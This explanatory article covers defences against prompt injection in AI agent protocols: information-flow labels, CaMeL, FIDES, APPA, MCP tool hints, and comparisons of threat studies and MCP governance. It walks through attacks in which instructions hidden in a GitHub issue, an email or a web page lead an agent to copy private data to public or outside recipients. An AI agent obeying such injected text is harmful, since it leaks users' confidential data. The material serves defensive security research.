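Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated the problem with GitHub's MCP server, which gives an agent access to a user's code repositories. The attacker writes instructions in an issue, normally a bug report or request, on a public repository. When the user asks the agent to deal with open issues, the agent reads private repositories and copies their contents into a public pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read. The user's credential authorizes every step. A sandbox has the same weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected prompt can still leak data in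 a plausible email if the sandbox permits outgoing mail.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares access control to a gate, which only determines whether an agent may use a resource. Information-flow control tracks the data after the agent gains access. Software labels each piece of data, copies the labels to anything derived from it, and checks them before the agent acts.

### Two labels and a rule for combining them

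An integrity label records whether a source may influence what the agent does. A confidentiality label records who may see the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine the labels of two pieces of data like this:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here, i is the integrity label and R is the set of permitted readers. The result is trusted only if both inputs are, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. The rule is deliberately cautious because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input shaped its answer, so the answer inherits the labels of everything the model read.

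Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarize the board document, compare it with an email from the supplier and send the result to the accountant. The supplier copied the accountant on the email, which contains a hidden instruction to send everything to a second address.

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board document | Trusted | Employee, finance director, accountant |
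| Supplier's email | Untrusted | Employee, supplier, accountant |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Employee, accountant |

Before the assistant sends anything, a policy engine outside the model checks integrity and confidentiality. The integrity check fails for any recipient, because the model had read the supplier's email before it issued the request to send. The confidentiality check passes for the accountant, who is allowed to read the summary, and fails for the second address.

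A company that requires both checks to pass would stop both messages. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a looser sample policy for posting to a chat channel, which allows the post if the decision came from a trusted context or if every recipient may already read the content, and otherwise prompts the user. Under that policy, the accountant gets the summary without a prompt, and the employee sees a warning about the second address. If the assistant had read only the board document, she could also deliberately have it send the summary to a new adviser who isn't on the list of readers.

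The same labels can catch leaks that involve no attacker. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to answer his unread mail. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't supposed to know them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read its draft, so it can't send the reply to Marco on its own.

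Despite the checks, the supplier's text can still distort the summary. Costa and colleagues restrict the direct copying of confidential data, but an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about that data from the agent's choices.

### CaMeL and FIDES

In the worked example, reading one email made the whole conversation untrusted. Two systems from 2025 avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Both build on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one of which handles untrusted text and has no tools.

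The first system is CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's planning model writes a plan from the user's request in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text, but it can't send instructions back to the planner. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, which a policy checks before every tool call.

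These records are needed because a correct plan can still use the wrong data. If the plan is to find the accountant's address in an email thread and send the summary there, an attacker can supply a false address without changing the plan. The record shows that the address came from the supplier's email, so the policy can reject it.

According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's main restriction is that the plan can't depend on what the tools return. CaMeL is therefore a poor fit for a request such as "read the accountant's email and do what she asks".

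FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. It stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only the variable names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model summarize it. The planner can also read the variable's contents, but this makes the planner's context untrusted, and the policy may then block later actions.

A third option is to ask the quarantined model a question with a restricted set of answers, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A yes or no carries one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so a company might let the planner act on it, although the attacker could still cause the wrong answer.

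Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated environments. They paired each task with every attack in its environment, and separately measured how many tasks each planner completed when there was no attack. These are the results with GPT-4o, excluding attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful:

| Planner | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
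| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text reduced the number of successful attacks, but only the label checks eliminated them. Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and FIDES reduced task completion by up to 30% on this benchmark. The loss was larger in the banking environment, where many tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other failures occurred because the model had trouble with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

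The zero result also depends on ideal labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive in data marked as trusted. This is a fair test of enforcement, but it doesn't show that a company would label its own data correctly.

### Fewer approvals and ways around a block

Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that task completion is too narrow a measure. Many products already ask a person to approve every consequential action, and labels can help identify which of those prompts are unnecessary. Their system, Prudentia, gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can choose a plan that needs fewer approvals.

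Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a source, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, endorsing the email once can replace ten approvals, but a user who misses an injected instruction in it also approves that instruction. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with an average of 19.2 approvals across the whole benchmark, while FIDES completed 75.7% but needed 36.8 approvals.

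*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to agent protocol messages. Its system can run in a gateway between an MCP client and its servers. Before each call, the gateway works out the label the call would produce. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one operation, because the conversation's existing label doesn't yet reflect the ledger's confidentiality. The gateway also checks the actual result before it reaches the model.

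When APPA blocks a call, it offers remedies such as approval for that one call, a trusted program that removes confidential details, or a temporary branch of the conversation. For example, the model can read an untrusted web page in a branch and return only a ticket number and a severity level. APPA then discards the rest. Branches need software that controls what the model reads, so a gateway alone can't provide them.

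No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs with three models, and APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and test. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office workflows, it completed 87–91%. Two versions of FIDES completed 36–46%, and attacks against them succeeded in 26–35% of runs. The comparison favours APPA because the FIDES policies left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and the required step order.

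Removing parts of APPA gives a better indication of its value. Without the remedies, completion on Bench-Corp fell to 35.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna, and without branches it fell to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case. Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo partly because current frontier models resist its attacks without a defence, so the older counts of blocked attacks are weak evidence of how much a newer model would gain.

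### What MCP carries today

Since March 2025, MCP has let servers attach four security-related hints to a tool:

| Hint | What it indicates | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people or systems | True |

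Missing hints default to the worst case, but Model Context Protocol (2026) reports in a March post that many servers omit hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Unlike FIDES labels, which apply to data, the hints describe the tool, so the file store's `read_document` has the same hints whether it returns a public notice or the board document.

During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information that it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling all such information hints and requiring clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. A malicious server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. If the client skips approval for read-only tools, the tool can then delete files without the user's approval.

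A label on a result would have the same weakness, because a malicious mail server could mark an attacker's email as trusted. A login can confirm which server wrote the label, but not that the label is correct. A client can safely accept a label that adds restrictions, since a false one only blocks useful work. It should accept a label that removes restrictions only if it has independent grounds to trust it, such as a company setting that names the server as reliable.

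Accurate hints also have a limit, because the danger often comes from a combination of tools. The maintainers cite Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A mail tool is much more dangerous in a conversation that already contains private data and untrusted content.

Microsoft has built prototypes that carry actual data labels in MCP's `_meta` field. If FIDES had kept the supplier's email in a variable, the assistant's call might look like this:

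```json
{
  "name": "send_summary",
  "arguments": {
    "recipient": "papers@accountant.example",
    "body": "Summary of the November board paper..."
  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$": {"integrity": "trusted", "confidentiality": "public"},
      "$.arguments.body": {
        "integrity": "untrusted",
        "confidentiality": ["employee", "accountant"]
      }
    }
  }
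}
```

`$` stands for the whole call, and the second entry overrides the call's label for the body. The planner chose the tool and recipient without reading the email, so the call is trusted even though the body is not.

GitHub's MCP server can now label its results if the user turns the feature on, and GitHub's command-line assistant has experimental support for checking the labels. Clients that don't recognize the labels ignore them. Microsoft also added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

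*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) proposes labelling tools instead of data, which takes less work. An administrator marks each tool's sources and destinations as high or low confidentiality, and a gateway tracks the session. In a case study, this blocked the GitHub attack. But a single tool may read both public and private repositories, in which case the developer has to split it in two or make it report what it read.

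### Proposals for standard labels

By March 2026, five proposals for new MCP annotations or related features were open. SEP-1913, on trust and sensitivity annotations, is the closest to information-flow control. It came from GitHub and OpenAI, which had found gaps while running MCP in production, and the March post from Model Context Protocol lists it as a draft. Another proposal covers governance and user interfaces, and the other three would each add one hint, for unsafe output, secrets or trust. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on its own proposal for labels and policies.

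In the March post, the maintainers suggest asking whether an annotation is a hint or a contract, which is a difficult test for these proposals. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, they would put it in the authorization layer, the transport or the running software instead of among the tool annotations. A label used to decide whether a confidential document may leave the company is clearly useful only when it is true.

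MCP also has content annotations, which are easy to confuse with the tool hints. The November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) lets servers attach them to content such as images and resource links. They indicate the content's intended audience and priority, which can help a client decide what to display, but they don't restrict where the content may go. The November 2026 roadmap from the Model Context Protocol maintainers says that most implementers haven't adopted these annotations and that they may be deprecated if they aren't useful. That remark doesn't cover the tool hints or SEP-1913, but a new trust label could also be deprecated if clients don't act on it.

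In messages between agents, A2A's message roles and ANP's signatures help identify the sender, but an integrity label needs more than the sender's identity. For example, the board summary comes from the company but may repeat the supplier's words. Eon's engineers noticed a similar lack of source information in A2A.

Labels sent between companies would also need shared names for people and groups. Even if the accountant's agent understood that only the employee and accountant may read the summary, the company would have to rely on the accountant's firm to enforce that restriction.

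### Labels that spread until they block everything

Under the combining rule, a label can only get stricter as the agent reads more. If the supplier hadn't copied the accountant on the email, the employee would be the only permitted reader of the summary, and sending it to the accountant would need her approval. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that further reading can't remove such a block. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the end point "label explosion", in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

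*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how far a better arrangement of agents could slow the spread of sensitive labels. The simulation ran more than 9,000 artificial tasks without a language model and counted a tool call as restricted if it introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Direct links between agents helped, because a central coordinator picks up the labels of everything it passes on. In 20-call tasks with four sensitive calls, the share of restricted calls was about 5 percentage points higher with a central coordinator than in the ideal arrangement.

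Dividing the work among more agents also helped, but it created more connections to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, while 20 have 190. Grouping the sensitive tools under particular agents reduced the spread further, but even the ideal arrangement couldn't stop it. In the simulation, an agent keeps every label it encounters, so the results don't show how much hidden variables or temporary branches would help.

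Another approach is to identify which inputs influenced the model's answer and regenerate the answer from those alone. Costa and colleagues describe this as an emerging technique but leave it out of FIDES. Otherwise, a person or trusted program has to relax the label. Kolluri and colleagues let users endorse untrusted data but chose not to let them lift confidentiality restrictions the same way, because whether a disclosure is proper depends on the situation. Prudentia instead prompts the user about each such disclosure, which brings back some of the prompts it was designed to remove.

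### Who assigns the labels

All these systems enforce whatever labels they receive, so even a perfect check can fail if a label is wrong. The documentation for GitHub's label code on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of software written in the Go language, shows how many judgements labelling requires. The code treats files in a private repository as trusted because only collaborators can change them, but files in a public repository as untrusted because outsiders can contribute. It always treats issues as untrusted. It labels a public repository's list of collaborators private because only people with permission to change the repository can see the list.

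The rule for private files would be risky in the company's file store. Only employees can upload board documents, so an administrator might mark them all as trusted. But in the original version of the request, the hidden sentence was on a supplier's page inside the board document. With the whole document marked as trusted, the injected email would pass the integrity check. Microsoft's sample policy would then let the email go to the attacker without a prompt, because it requires only a trusted context. A policy that also required the recipient to be a permitted reader would still block it, since the attacker isn't one.

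More detailed labels could mark that page separately, but somebody would have to record where each page came from. These labels also help only if the software can keep the labeled parts apart. GitHub's server labels an entire search result private if any matching repository is private, because the items enter the model's context together and the model could copy any of them into its next message.

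Automation can reduce the work of labeling. Microsoft suggests marking results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. Costa and colleagues take an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but concede that someone may have shared it more widely. They also suggest that a company could upgrade a document to trusted after an injection detector clears it. But the detector can make mistakes, and the policy engine would enforce the resulting wrong labels as strictly as any others.

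APPA lets a company start without labelling all its tools. It treats results from unlabelled tools as unknown and blocks an action only if the action depends on a missing label that no approved method can supply. Administrators still have to write accurate rules for sensitive actions.

Labels also can't make a malicious MCP server safe to connect to. FIDES and Prudentia assume that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy. If the supplier ran the mail server, the supplier could put the hidden instruction in the mail tool's description, or have the server send the summary to someone other than the approved recipient.

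## Studies that judge several protocols by one list of threats

Like trust labels, each agent protocol helps against some threats and not others. Several research teams have each written a list of threats and checked the protocols against it, but their results differ sharply. One team ranks A2A last of three protocols, while another finds that A2A passes more checks than any of the other four protocols in its study.

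### Risk ratings from design documents

Anbiaee and colleagues, who ran the experiment in which a client sent payments to the wrong provider, also rated MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora on twelve risks. They assigned four risks to each stage of a protocol's life:

| Stage | Risks |
| --- | --- |
| Creation and configuration | Weak identity checks; unsigned registration files; colliding names; no basic security policy for newcomers |
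| Operation | Tools or agents of unverified origin; leaks of context; excessive or reused permissions; no limits on resource use |
| Update and maintenance | Old credentials that still work; a return to vulnerable versions; unverified updates; uncontrolled changes in dependencies |

For each risk, the team rated likelihood (L) and impact (I) as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). Likelihood combines how easily an attacker could exploit the design with how exposed a typical deployment is. Impact covers the damage and how far it spreads. The overall risk is R = L × I:

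| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High impact | 3 (medium) | 6 (high) | 9 (high) |
| Medium impact | 2 (low) | 4 (medium) | 6 (high) |
| Low impact | 1 (low) | 2 (low) | 3 (medium) |

The numbers only rank the risks, so a 6 isn't twice as dangerous as a 3. A small disagreement can also change a risk's category. If the impact is high, for example, raising the likelihood from low to medium turns a medium risk into a high one.

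These ratings are expert judgements that Anbiaee and colleagues based on specifications and design documents instead of incident data, because the protocols were new and had few public deployments. They conclude that creation and configuration is the most important stage for security in all four protocols, since everything later relies on the identities and trust relationships set up then. In A2A, for example, a client that accepts a false agent card at the start will send every later task to the wrong agent, even over a properly encrypted connection.

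The team also tabulated 15 threats from earlier research and linked 13 of them to MCP, four to A2A and none to ANP or Agora. When it reasoned from the protocols' designs instead, it listed 17 possible threats, of which 14 apply to A2A, 13 to MCP, 10 to Agora and eight to ANP. Much of the difference between protocols in the first count therefore probably reflects how closely researchers had studied each one.

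### Attacks on running software

In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) assessed protocols against a list of 14 vulnerability types. They attacked software for CORAL, in which agents can pay each other through a blockchain, and for ACP, which was already merging into A2A. They rated A2A from earlier literature, without testing it.

In all 50 trials against CORAL's official server, an attacker with a valid session number but the wrong secret key could listen to the session. The server also accepted an invented agent name and let the attacker open 20 sessions without reaching any limit. But it rejected every forged or replayed message and never leaked data from one session into another.

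The defenses that worked may fail against an attacker who also exploits the flaws. The server rejects a forged message that lacks the identifier of a live connection, but somebody who exploits the login flaw might be able to get that identifier. Louck and colleagues leave this combined attack to future work.

For ACP, the team built its own simulation and set it to check only some signatures, as a careless operator might. Altered and replayed messages got through, and an attacker obtained made-up passport numbers. The test shows why that setting is dangerous, but it provides little evidence about an ACP server that checks every signature.

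Louck and colleagues then calculated a score for each protocol:

exposure = confirmed vulnerabilities + 0.5 × partial vulnerabilities

A2A scored 12, ACP 9 and CORAL 7, where a higher score means greater exposure. The ranking is unreliable. A2A has the worst score, although the study didn't include any attacks on it. CORAL's score is based on five confirmed and four partial vulnerabilities, but the paper's detailed table lists four confirmed and seven "theoretical" ones that the team didn't test. Depending on how those seven are counted, CORAL's score could be from 4 to 11, and 11 would rank it as more exposed than ACP.

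### Specifications as formal models

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, wrote eleven principles for agent protocols, such as that every agent must have a verifiable identity and that sensitive actions need the user's consent. They then translated each protocol's specification into TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A program called a model checker searches the states the system can reach for one that breaks a principle.

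For delegation, the principle is

delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]

An agent should be able to give another agent only permissions that it already has. In A2A, the checker found a sequence in which an agent receives a permission and passes on a broader one. Nothing in A2A's specification forbids this.

Zheng and Zhang divide failed checks into violations of a "must", departures from a "should", and cases where the specification has no rule. A2A's delegation failure is of the last kind, so it supports a request for a new rule more than a bug report.

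A fuller version followed in June. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, checked five protocols and ran 80 tests on real software. Their results for three of the protocols were:

| Check | MCP | A2A | ANP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message format | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Session lifecycle | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Identity | Fail | Pass | Pass |
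| Proof of advertised abilities | Fail | Pass | Not applied |
| Revocation of credentials | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Limits on delegation | Not applied | Fail | Not applied |
| Protection from injected instructions | Fail | Not applied | Not applied |
| Explicit consent | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Complete audit trail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Safe defaults after errors | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Safety in combination | Fail | Fail | Fail |

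None of the five protocols passed any of the last seven checks. A2A and ANP look better than MCP because of the first four checks, which cover messages, sessions and identity.

The checker tested sequences of up to 12 operations. Any failure it found is a real failure of the model, but a pass doesn't rule out an attack that takes more than 12 operations.

### Two safe connections that are unsafe together

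Suppose the company's file server can read private documents but can't send anything outside. A separate A2A connection can send messages to outside agents but has no access to private documents. Neither can leak the board document by itself. The assistant, however, uses both:

{read private documents} ∪ {send outside} = {read private documents, send outside}

The supplier can now use its hidden sentence to instruct the assistant to read the document over MCP and send it over A2A, with each message following its own protocol.

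Zheng and Zhang call the missing property composition safety. A security property that holds for two protocols separately can fail once a "bridge" (here, the assistant) connects them. They modelled five combinations, and 20 of 21 checks failed. In June, Zheng and colleagues modelled eight combinations, and 30 of 43 checks failed. The researchers had also changed the list of checks, so the lower failure rate isn't evidence that the protocols improved.

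In the main example, injected text from an MCP tool reaches the bridge, which then gives an A2A agent more authority than anyone had granted it. Neither protocol's log records the whole sequence. The example is weaker support for the principle because MCP and A2A had each already failed a related check on their own.

Zheng and colleagues retell a clearer case from the security company Snyk. One MCP server fetched web pages and another converted files to Markdown, a simple text format. A hidden instruction on a web page led the agent to read a local file through the second server and send it out through the first. The attack didn't rely on a bug in either server, so fixing them individually wouldn't have stopped it. Zheng and colleagues found that no protocol assigns responsibility for the security of the bridge.

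The *InterSAGE* paper adopts composition safety in its threat model and says its credentials close such gaps "by construction". Permissions that can only narrow would stop the A2A agent from gaining extra authority, but they wouldn't stop the Snyk attack if the agent legitimately held both permissions.

These models also leave out how a language model makes its choices, so a failed check shows that the rules permit an attack, but not whether it would succeed against a particular assistant. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) addresses that question with a controlled experiment in which live language models handle data passing from MCP to A2A.

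### Ratings that are out of date or doubtful

Louck and colleagues describe A2A's agent cards as unsigned, but A2A had added a signature field about three months before their paper appeared. Zheng and Zhang describe signing as optional, which is still correct. The pass that A2A received in June for proof of advertised abilities seems generous, because a client can still accept an unsigned card.

Anbiaee and colleagues list the lack of a limit on token lifetimes as a threat to A2A alone. A2A leaves the limit to the login service, but Zheng and Zhang quote MCP's rules as only recommending that tokens expire, so the same criticism applies to both protocols. Louck and colleagues describe A2A as using short-lived tokens in one part of their paper and fault it for long-lived ones in another.

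Anbiaee and colleagues warn that an attacker could capture an MCP token and reuse it. The attacker could still reuse it at the server it was issued for, but audience binding now prevents reuse at other servers that follow the rules.

The same paper says that MCP servers enforce a sandbox, and it lists escape from the sandbox as a threat. But MCP only recommends a sandbox for local servers. Where the host doesn't provide one, malicious code runs unconfined, so the risk is greater than the paper implies. The paper also says that "MCP v1.2" added authentication, but MCP identifies its revisions by date, and authorization is still optional.

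One of the eleven principles requires credentials to expire when a session closes. MCP failed this check, but its July 2026 revision removed protocol sessions, so the check no longer applies as written. However, a token can still outlast the task it was issued for.

Zheng and colleagues call MCP's official toolkit non-compliant because the specification says servers must sanitize tool outputs, and the toolkit passed five injected texts through unchanged. The rule is addressed to servers, so it is unclear whether a toolkit breaks it. The researchers' tests of three official servers, which also let injected text through, are better evidence of non-compliance. But a server that fetches web pages cannot reliably recognize every sentence that a model might obey, so its developer may be unable to comply fully.

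*A2ABreak* (2026) avoids some of these problems by analysing version 1.0 of A2A and examining whether attacks remain possible when everyone follows the rules. Its comparison with MCP is less reliable because it describes MCP servers as under the host's full control, which isn't true of a remote server that another company runs.

### How the list shapes the ranking

Louck and colleagues checked CORAL and ACP for weaknesses they had identified in A2A in an earlier paper, so A2A was almost bound to do badly. Several items on their list, such as strong customer authentication, also matter most for payments, which CORAL, unlike A2A, was designed to handle.

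Zheng and colleagues' list has the opposite effect. They didn't apply the check for injected instructions to A2A or ANP, although both can carry a message that contains the supplier's hidden sentence. Louck and colleagues do count injection against A2A. Zheng and colleagues also treat denial of service as not applicable to A2A because it has no central registry, while Anbiaee and colleagues list missing limits on resource use as a risk for all four protocols they study. Anbiaee and colleagues' choice is more sensible, since an attacker can flood an individual agent with tasks.

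ANP's results show that much also depends on how researchers interpret a protocol. In March, Zheng and Zhang called it the "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and treated it as the least mature of the five. In June, Zheng and colleagues credited it with the strongest built-in mechanisms, including decentralized identity and end-to-end encryption. ANP's white paper had described both features the year before.

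The studies agree more on particular weaknesses than on rankings. All three teams found that permissions can outlast the reason for granting them, and both Louck's and Zheng's teams found that A2A has no explicit consent mechanism. These findings are more useful to a company than a total score, which gives equal weight to problems that may differ greatly in importance. For example, if the company has put the accountant's public key in the assistant's configuration, thousands of fake agents in a public directory pose little danger to the board summary. But a token that still works after the company has changed accountants could let the old firm keep reading the company's papers.

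## How a security change gets into a standard

The employee's company can make its own tokens expire sooner, but the other servers its assistant uses will do the same only if their operators choose to or the standard changes. A few people decide whether MCP changes, and the other protocols have their own decision-makers.

### Who decides

MCP joined the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, on December 9, 2025, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded the new body with support from Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions. Under MCP's governance rules, core maintainers vote on changes to the specification, and two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision.

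Seats belong to individuals rather than companies, partly to prevent "capture by any single organization", according to the Model Context Protocol proposal that set up this system. The core maintainers include people from Google, Microsoft, AWS and OpenAI, but Anthropic, which created MCP, remains influential. Soria Parra co-invented the protocol there, and Delimarsky works there after moving from Microsoft, as Model Context Protocol (2026) reported when he became a lead maintainer in April.

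The other core maintainers can't remove the veto on their own initiative, because only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment to the governance rules. An amendment also needs the support of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that holds the project. The lead maintainers are expected to explain their decisions publicly. The specification's open licence lets a dissatisfied company publish its own version, but the company would have to persuade others to use it.

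A2A and the skill format now belong to the same foundation. In 2025 A2A's technical steering committee had members from Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Having one foundation for all three could make it easier to fix flaws that appear only when an assistant combines them, but it doesn't by itself make anyone responsible for those flaws.

ANP's developers run it as an open-source project and discuss drafts in a W3C community group. Anyone can join the group, and its reports are not W3C standards. NIST publishes guidance that companies can adopt, but does not control any of these protocols.

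The IETF has more direct influence because MCP and A2A both use its OAuth standards. MCP's maintainers can decide which parts of OAuth to require, but changing OAuth itself takes agreement at the IETF.

### From proposal to specification

Changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), a process that Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced in July 2025 and modelled on similar schemes for the programming languages Python and Rust. According to Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, bug fixes and clarifications don't need a SEP, but a change to how authorization works does. It now goes through these steps:

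1. The author persuades a working group, which develops one area of the protocol, to sponsor the idea. A proposal that has no sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant.
2. The author writes the proposal, including its security implications, and builds a working prototype.
3. The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, accept the proposal, reject it or return it with comments.
4. The author adds the specification text and completes a reference implementation. Somebody also writes a conformance test, which checks whether software follows the new rules.
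5. The sponsor verifies all this and marks the proposal as final. The change then waits for the next release.

In March 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) called the core maintainers' review of every SEP a "bottleneck" and planned to let trusted working groups accept proposals in their own areas. Working group leads can now close a proposal, subject to appeal, but the core maintainers still decide which ones to accept.

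Requiring a sponsor should filter out weak proposals before they reach the core maintainers, but it could also delay a good one in an area without an established working group. For example, DPoP, which ties tokens to keys, belongs to an Agent Identity Working Group that was still forming in November. The core maintainers can sponsor a proposal themselves, but this is an exception under the guidelines.

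### Replacing dynamic client registration

The replacement of dynamic client registration shows how long a change can take. MCP began recommending dynamic registration in March 2025 so that an assistant could register itself with a login service it had never used. The software engineer Kenton Varda said that "practically nobody" had implemented it before MCP (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Client registration soon caused problems. The same assistant on a Windows laptop and a Mac would create two records at the login service, as *Evolving OAuth Client Registration in the Model Context Protocol* (Carleton, 2025) explains. An administrator might find thousands of records for one program, with no safe way to tell a client that its ID had expired. Anyone could also add records without logging in, so attackers could overload the database. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for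 MCP Authorization (SEP-991)*, a proposal to change GitLab's own login service, estimated more than a million registered instances, each with a permanent record.

A malicious program could also register under a trusted product's name, and the employee would see that name when asked to approve access.

Carleton and Parecki (2025) proposed client metadata documents as the replacement for dynamic registration. They considered keeping it and adding signed statements about the software, but judged this more complex. They also rejected compulsory manual registration, because a developer can't register an assistant in advance with servers that don't exist yet.

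| Date | Step | Time since proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 7, 2025 | Carleton and Parecki create SEP-991 | |
| October 8, 2025 | IETF's OAuth group adopts the underlying draft | 3 months |
| November 25, 2025 | MCP recommends metadata documents and makes dynamic registration optional | 4½ months |
| July 28, 2026 | MCP deprecates dynamic registration | Almost 13 months |
| September 2027 | First scheduled release that could remove it | About 26 months |

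The proposal's record gives no separate acceptance date. It also lists no sponsor, so under today's rules the proposal could not have gone to formal review in that form.

The two standards bodies influenced each other. At an OAuth group meeting in September 2025, a participant recommended the MCP maintainers' blog post as a comparison of the two methods, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). In November, Parecki and Smith (2025), in *Client ID Metadata Document*, told the group that MCP planned to adopt their draft. Aaron Parecki, an employee of the login company Okta, co-wrote both the IETF draft and the MCP proposal. This probably helped keep the two aligned, but it also gave one vendor's employee a large part in both.

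The formal deprecation is less well documented. Under MCP's policy, deprecating a feature requires a SEP that gives reasons and a migration path. MCP's *Deprecated Features* (2026) instead cites pull request 2858, an ordinary change to the repository, and MCP's index lists no SEP with that number. The maintainers may have thought that SEP-991 had already settled the matter, but it only made dynamic registration optional. MCP's August roadmap post nevertheless describes the July deprecations as the first to follow the policy.

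### What has to happen before removal

Dynamic registration can be removed starting with the first MCP revision released on or after July 28, 2027. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), a migration guide written shortly before the final release, gives July 28 as the earliest removal date, but the first release scheduled after that date is in September. Jaiswal also tells developers to switch to explicit registration with each login service, whereas the final specification directs them to metadata documents.

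Before dynamic registration can be removed, the core maintainers must decide to remove it while preparing a release and confirm that metadata documents are still part of the specification, but they don't need a second SEP. In practice, they will also have to consider login services that don't support metadata documents, because MCP keeps dynamic registration available for them. The July release even fixed a dynamic registration problem that had caused some login services to reject desktop programs.

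The replacement, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), is still an IETF working group draft. The latest version came out on November 2 and expires in May 2027 unless it is updated. Under MCP's policy, the maintainers could remove dynamic registration, which the IETF standardized in 2015, before the IETF finishes the replacement. According to the draft, the new method works less well for programs without a stable public web address. Like dynamic registration, it also can't stop local malware from impersonating a desktop assistant.

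Four and a half months from proposal to release is fast for a standard, but MCP was also spreading fast. By July 2026, its four main software development kits (SDKs) had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the MCP release announcement. Automated builds can download the same kit many times, so this isn't a count of users. But developers built a lot of software while dynamic registration was the recommended method, and each login service that supports only that method makes it harder to remove.

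### A slower and more predictable calendar

After the postponed release on March 30, 2027, MCP's maintainers plan to publish a new revision every six months. The Model Context Protocol roadmap sets the soft freeze 2.5 months before the release, in mid-January. Accepted proposals must be final and merged by then to be included.

Suppose someone discovers in February 2027 that an MCP feature is unsafe and needs a replacement. The March release would already be closed to new proposals, so the replacement and the deprecation could first appear in September 2027. The old feature would have to stay for at least twelve months after that, so the earliest it would likely be removed is September 2028, 19 months after the discovery. If the 2028 release came a few days earlier in September than the 2027 one, removal would have to wait until March 2029.

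MCP adopted its deprecation policy after handling earlier removals inconsistently. The deprecation proposal gives the example of batching, which let a client send several requests in one message. The maintainers added it in March 2025 and removed it that June, without a deprecation period. Other features remained "deprecated" or "soft-deprecated" with no removal date. Large companies that use MCP complained about having to support old versions indefinitely, which they called "corrosive tech debt". The policy's twelve-month minimum deprecation period gives SDK maintainers one release cycle to support a replacement and everyone else another to adopt it.

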